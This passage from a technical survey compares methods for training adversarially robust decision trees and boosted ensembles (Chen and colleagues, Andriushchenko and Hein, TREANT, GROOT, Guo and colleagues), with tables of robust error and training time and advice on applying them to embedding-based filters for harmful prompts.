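Their loss for one text is e^(−m), where m is how far the ensemble score favours the correct class. Training a new tree works like this:

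1. For each text, add up the worst reachable leaf of every existing tree, as in the fast proof described in the previous section. The total, M, is a lower bound on m under attack.
2. For each coordinate and threshold, find the two leaf outputs that minimise the sum of e^(−(M + v)) over the texts. Here v is the output in favour of the correct class, and a text in the ambiguity set gets the worse of the two outputs.
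3. Keep the split with the lowest sum. Send each text down every branch it can reach, so a text in the ambiguity set goes down both, and repeat.
4. Remove splits from the finished tree if necessary, until the tree as a whole lowers the bound on the training loss.

For a fixed threshold, the sum in step 2 is a convex function of the two outputs, so the program can reliably find its minimum.

The next table applies step 2 to the 200 texts of the earlier example, with M = 0 for each text. The loss without a split is 200. The middle row shows a third threshold, which also sends 80 harmful and 20 harmless texts to the left but has only 50 texts within ε. Of these 50, 20 harmful and 5 harmless texts are on the left, and 5 harmful and 20 harmless texts are on the right.

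| Texts within ε of the threshold | Ordinary leaf outputs | Ordinary loss | Robust leaf outputs | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (coordinate 17) | ±0.69 | 160 | 0 | 200 |
| 50 | ±0.69 | 160 | ±0.20 | 196 |
| 0 (coordinate 52) | ±0.42 | 183 | ±0.42 | 183 |

At the first threshold, the best robust outputs are both zero, so the split is useless under attack. At the second, the outputs shrink to less than a third of their ordinary size. Keeping them at ±0.69 would raise the worst-case loss to 220, which is worse than not splitting.

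The bound M also changes how much weight each text gets when the next tree is trained. The first text in the earlier five-stump example has a score of +2.0, so ordinary training with this loss would give it a weight of e^(−2), or 0.14. An attacker with a budget of 0.010 can lower its score to −0.4, so robust training gives it a weight of e^(0.4), or 1.49, about 11 times as much. Chen and colleagues' method computes each text's slope and curvature from its unattacked score, so it would still give this text little weight.

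Ensembles of stumps can be trained to minimise the true worst-case loss instead of a bound on it. In Andriushchenko and Hein's tests, stumps trained on the bound were about as robust and took, on average, a quarter of the time to train.

### Four ways of training compared

Andriushchenko and Hein compared ordinary training, adversarial training and the two robust methods on trees of depth four. They computed the robust error with the exact program. Each cell below shows the ordinary error, followed by the robust error.

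| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 0.4%, 89.6% | 2.3%, 15.1% | 0.5%, 6.9% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| Digits 1 and 5, 0.3 | 0.1%, 90.7% | 1.3%, 9.0% | 0.3%, 2.9% | 0.2%, 1.3% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7%, 99.8% | 5.5%, 14.1% | 3.1%, 13.2% | 3.6%, 8.0% |
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7%, 81.0% | 0.0%, 27.0% | 0.7%, 13.1% | 0.7%, 6.6% |
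| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7%, 55.2% | 26.6%, 46.8% | 22.1%, 40.3% | 27.3%, 35.7% |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 3.4%, 41.6% | 10.9%, 24.8% | 10.2%, 24.2% | 6.9%, 21.3% |
| Speed limit 100 and roadworks signs, 0.031 | 0.9%, 6.0% | 1.0%, 8.4% | 1.5%, 9.7% | 2.6%, 4.7% |
| Speed limits 30 and 70, 0.031 | 14.2%, 31.4% | 16.2%, 26.7% | 11.5%, 28.8% | 13.8%, 20.9% |

On the digits 2 and 6, ordinary training left 89.6% of the images open to attack. Adversarial training reduced this to 15.1%, Chen and colleagues' method to 6.9%, and training on the bound to 3.8%. Trees trained on the bound misclassified about six more of the 1,990 unattacked images than ordinarily trained trees did.

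Training on the bound had the lowest robust error on all eight datasets, but on the diabetes data it made more errors on unperturbed inputs than any other method. On the speed limit 100 and roadworks signs, adversarial training and Chen and colleagues' method both had a higher robust error than ordinary training.

Adversarial training did poorly for the reasons given earlier, and its models were very small. On the digits 2 and 6, it worked best on held-out data with 6 trees, while training on the bound worked best with 88.

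It is unclear from this comparison how much of the advantage over Chen and colleagues comes from the bound, because Andriushchenko and Hein also used a different loss function and limited every leaf output to between −1 and 1, which they found helpful. On all ten digits, their robust error was 12.5%, compared with 31.2% for Chen and colleagues, but their trees had up to 30 levels rather than 8.

They also compared their trees with three neural networks trained for provable robustness. On the ten digits, the trees had a certified robust error of 12.46%, lower than two of the networks but higher than the best one, which had 8.05%.

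### TREANT and GROOT

TREANT, a 2020 method by Calzavara and colleagues, lets the developer describe the attacker with rules. Each rule states which values of a feature an attacker can change, by how much, and how much of the attacker's total budget the change uses. Training then minimises the worst-case loss directly. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, explain that this is slow because TREANT works out every possible attack in advance, which takes exponential time, and runs an iterative solver to optimise the loss.

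Their own method, GROOT, is closer to Chen and colleagues'. It scores a split by its Gini impurity, which is 2q(1 − q) for a group with a share q of harmful texts. This is 0 if all the texts belong to one class and highest if the classes are equally common. The attacker tries to maximize the average impurity of the two sides by giving both the same mix of classes.

GROOT uses a formula to find how many texts the attacker should move. If only harmful texts can move, the number of movable texts that the attacker puts on the left is

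x = (L₀R₁ + L₀I₁ − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

L and R count the texts fixed on the left and right, I counts the movable ones, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for harmless and harmful. Suppose 20 harmless texts are on the left and 80 on the right. Of 100 harmful texts, 10 are fixed on each side and 80 can move. The formula gives x = 10, so the attacker puts 10 of the movable texts on the left and 70 on the right. Each side then has equal numbers of harmless and harmful texts.

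GROOT rounds x if it is not a whole number and limits it to the possible range if it falls outside. When both classes can move, GROOT uses a similar formula to find the zero-gain attack on coordinate 17, which Chen and colleagues' four cases do not cover. GROOT also tries more thresholds. For a text at 3.3 and a budget of 0.2, it tries 3.3 as well as 3.1 and 3.5, where the ambiguity set changes.

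Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth four on 14 tabular datasets and allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.1. Accuracy under attack averaged 56% for ordinary trees, 75% for Chen and colleagues' method, and 77% for both TREANT and GROOT. On email spam with 57 features, it was 34% for ordinary trees, 84% for both Chen and colleagues' method and TREANT, and 87% for GROOT. GROOT ran about 100 times as fast as TREANT. Vos and Verwer (2021) later published a version under the same title that also trains random forests and takes seconds to minutes.

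Greedy methods such as these choose one split at a time, so a better tree may exist. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer used general-purpose solvers to search for the most robust tree of a given size, and found that the greedy methods were close to optimal. This suggests that better optimisation of single small trees would add little robustness, but the result may not hold for large ensembles.

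### Fast training with a guarantee

GROOT's score can still underestimate an attack. After choosing a split, GROOT assigns each movable text to one side, although the attacker can choose the side separately for every text and every finished tree. Guo, Teng and colleagues prove in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (2022) that minimising the worst-case Gini impurity only minimises a lower bound on a worst-case loss, so a low impurity does not guarantee a low loss. They also found that, on some datasets, the training error under attack rose as GROOT's trees and those of Chen and colleagues grew.

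Their own method counts a training text as an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong class. It tracks how many such leaves each text can already reach. If a text can reach a wrong leaf in another branch, no split in the current branch can prevent the error, so the method ignores that text when choosing the split. It adds a split only if doing so reduces the number of errors under attack.

To build an ensemble, the method gives each tree a vote of weight

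α = ½ ln((1 − e) / e)

where e is the weighted share of training texts that an attacker can make the tree misclassify. It then multiplies the weight of each of those texts by e^α (with e here the base of natural logarithms) and the weight of every other text by e^(−α). Training stops if the share exceeds one half, because the tree then does worse than guessing under attack.

| Method | What training optimises | Training time for n examples |
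|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Gain in the worst of four cases | n log n |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | Upper bound on the worst-case loss | n² |
| TREANT | Worst-case loss of one tree | n², and exponential in the number of attack rules |
| GROOT | Worst-case Gini impurity of each split | n log n |
| Optimal robust trees | Errors under attack, over all trees of a given size | exponential in n |
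| Guo and colleagues | Errors under attack, one split at a time | n log n |

Guo and colleagues compared ensembles on 18 datasets and stopped any method that ran for more than 12 hours on one processor core. The next table shows accuracy under attack on some of these datasets. The features run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.1 is 5% of the range.

| Data (features), budget | Ordinary random forest | Chen and colleagues | GROOT forest | Andriushchenko and Hein | Guo and colleagues |
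|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam (57), 0.05 | 0% | 49% | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Movement sensors (561), 0.1 | 83% | 64% | 79% | 87% | 86% |
| Digits 2 and 6 (784), 0.4 | 0% | 84% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Sneakers and ankle boots (784), 0.2 | 14% | 74% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Photos of aeroplanes and dogs (3,072), 0.1 | 30% | 31% | 53% | no result | 69% |

Their method did significantly better than the GROOT forests on 15 of the 18 datasets and never significantly worse. Against Andriushchenko and Hein's method, it won on nine datasets, tied on seven and lost on two, but three of the wins were on photo datasets where the slower method ran out of time. Its main advantage is that it trained about ten times as fast for about the same robustness.

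Of the datasets tested, the movement-sensor data are the closest to a sentence embedding in number of features. On these data, the ordinary random forest unexpectedly did better under attack than the GROOT forest and much better than Chen and colleagues' boosted trees. This is a good reason to include an ordinary forest in every comparison.

### Training time and checking time

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* tuned eight methods on six tabular datasets, using at most 10,000 examples from each. It set the test budget at the size of change for which attacks on an ordinary random forest succeeded about 10% of the time, and tuned the training budget as a separate setting. The table shows median accuracy under attack and median training time. The paper's version of Andriushchenko and Hein's method used stumps.

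| Data | Ordinary boosted trees | Chen and colleagues, boosted | Andriushchenko and Hein | GROOT forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 3%, 2.2 s | 41%, 3.1 s | 78%, 2,823 s | 76%, 2.5 s |
| Malware | 45%, 1.9 s | 46%, 14 s | 60%, 442 s | 58%, 3.2 s |
| Ionosphere | 80%, 0.2 s | 80%, 0.3 s | 90%, 36 s | 92%, 0.5 s |
| German credit | 66%, 0.2 s | 70%, 0.4 s | 72%, 15 s | 69%, 0.6 s |
| Wine | 84%, 0.1 s | 87%, 0.2 s | 83%, 11 s | 86%, 0.4 s |
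| Adult income | 81%, 0.4 s | 85%, 0.4 s | 85%, 287 s | 84%, 0.6 s |

The researchers write that Chen and colleagues' boosted trees brought no gain in robustness, and that they do not know why. But their median results show the method doing better than ordinary boosting on five of the six datasets, though the gain was large only on card fraud. The method fell far behind the best methods on card fraud and malware.

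Another puzzling result in the card-fraud test is that an ordinary forest's score fell from 77% to 10% under attack, although the attack budget was meant to let only about a tenth of attacks succeed. High robustness can also be misleading, because a model that nearly always predicts the more common class is hard to attack. The researchers suspect that some of the ordinary boosted models do this.

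Training random forests on noisy copies of the data gave mixed results. On the ionosphere data, accuracy under attack was 88%, compared with 83% for an ordinary forest, but on German credit it was 50%, compared with 70%. Random noise is therefore not a dependable substitute for robust training.

A developer who tunes for robustness has to verify every candidate model, so fast training doesn't always make the whole process fast. GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while verifying Andriushchenko and Hein's models took about a tenth of their training time. The boosted models were generally the easiest to verify.

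### Why weak coordinates limit robust training

Robust training on an embedding can succeed only if some coordinates separate the classes by more than the attacker can move them. Suppose the harmful and harmless texts have bell-shaped distributions in one coordinate, with equal standard deviations and means half a standard deviation apart. A threshold halfway between the means classifies 60% of the texts correctly. If the attacker can move every text by 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy falls to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. A split on such a coordinate stays useful only if the distance between the means is more than twice the distance the attacker can move a text, or 0.6 standard deviations here.

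Combining many weak coordinates does not help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change them all at once. A classifier that sums 100 independent coordinates of this kind is 99% accurate without an attack, but its accuracy falls to 93% under an attack with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations and to 31% at 0.3.

At the larger budget, better training could not make the classifier more accurate under attack. The attacker can move every text's embedding a quarter of a standard deviation towards the other class in each coordinate, which gives the two classes exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

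A developer can check for this problem before training by dividing the difference between the class means by the standard deviation within the classes for each coordinate. If almost no coordinate has a ratio of at least twice the intended budget, robust training will probably produce a poor classifier.

The requirement is milder if only people who write one class of text try to evade the filter, because the means then need to differ by one budget instead of two. People who write harmless prompts rarely want a filter to block them, and GROOT has a setting for this case. It also lets the developer set the share of harmful texts whose writers try to evade the filter. If that share is small, this setting reduces the loss of ordinary accuracy.

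Vos and Verwer also compute an upper limit on the accuracy that any model can reach under attack. If the embeddings of a harmful and a harmless text differ by at most 2ε in every coordinate, the attacker can move both to the same vector, and every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. A matching algorithm counts these pairs, using each text at most once.

This limit will often be too loose to be useful on embeddings. With 384 independent coordinates, two random texts usually differ by about four standard deviations in at least one coordinate, so they would form such a pair only at a budget of about two standard deviations. Comparing the class means can reveal problems at much smaller budgets.

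### Setting the budget on an embedding

The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Andriushchenko and Hein use one budget for all features, so a developer who sets the budget in standard deviations, as suggested earlier, should standardise the coordinates first. If the software requires values from 0 to 1, the developer should instead give it a separate budget for each coordinate. Chen and colleagues note that this is possible, and GROOT supports it.

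With a bell-shaped distribution and a budget of 0.3 standard deviations, about 24% of the texts fall in the ambiguity set of a threshold in the middle. The share rises to about 50% at 0.67 standard deviations, the change that a typing error caused in short sentences. The class means would then have to be more than 1.3 standard deviations apart, which is likely true of few coordinates. Training against a cube large enough to cover typing errors will therefore probably reduce accuracy too much.

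Giving each training text its own box, built from edited versions of that text like the boxes of Casadio and colleagues, may work better. The ambiguity set of a threshold would then contain the texts whose boxes extend across it. Chen and colleagues' four cases and Andriushchenko and Hein's choice of leaf values would both work with this definition, but the published programs would need changes, and the idea is untested on trees.

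Cost-aware training is less useful for sentence embeddings. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is part of a line of work that replaces the standard norms with other measures of what an attacker can do. This approach suits data where some features are easier to fake than others. Embedding coordinates can't be assigned separate levels of difficulty, because changing a word moves nearly all of them together.

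### Training cost and software

For most of these methods, training time grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so 1,536 coordinates take about four times as long as 384. The number of texts matters more for Andriushchenko and Hein's method, because its training time grows with the square of that number. With 10,000 texts and 384 coordinates, choosing the splits for one level of a tree takes about 4 × 10^10 basic steps. At a billion steps per second, training 250 trees of depth four would take about 11 hours.

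The first split alone would take more than two days on Ayub and Majumdar's largest test, which has 374,000 training prompts and 1,536 coordinates. Trying only 100 thresholds per coordinate, much as XGBoost does in its faster mode, would reduce that to about a minute. This would probably reduce robustness only slightly, since neighbouring thresholds on a large dataset have almost the same texts nearby.

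Researchers have published code for most of the methods. Chen and colleagues' program, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms as *robusttrees*, is a modified copy of XGBoost that keeps its other features. Guo and colleagues ran public code for TREANT, GROOT, optimal robust trees, and Andriushchenko and Hein's method in their comparison. Developers may have to adapt these research programs to current software.

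A useful first experiment would train an ordinary XGBoost model, an ordinary random forest, a GROOT forest and Andriushchenko and Hein's model on the same embeddings, with training budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The developer should test every model at the same budgets, regardless of its training budget, and report ordinary accuracy, upper and lower bounds on the robust error, and accuracy on reworded texts. Without the last figure, a model could score well by resisting changes that no text can produce.
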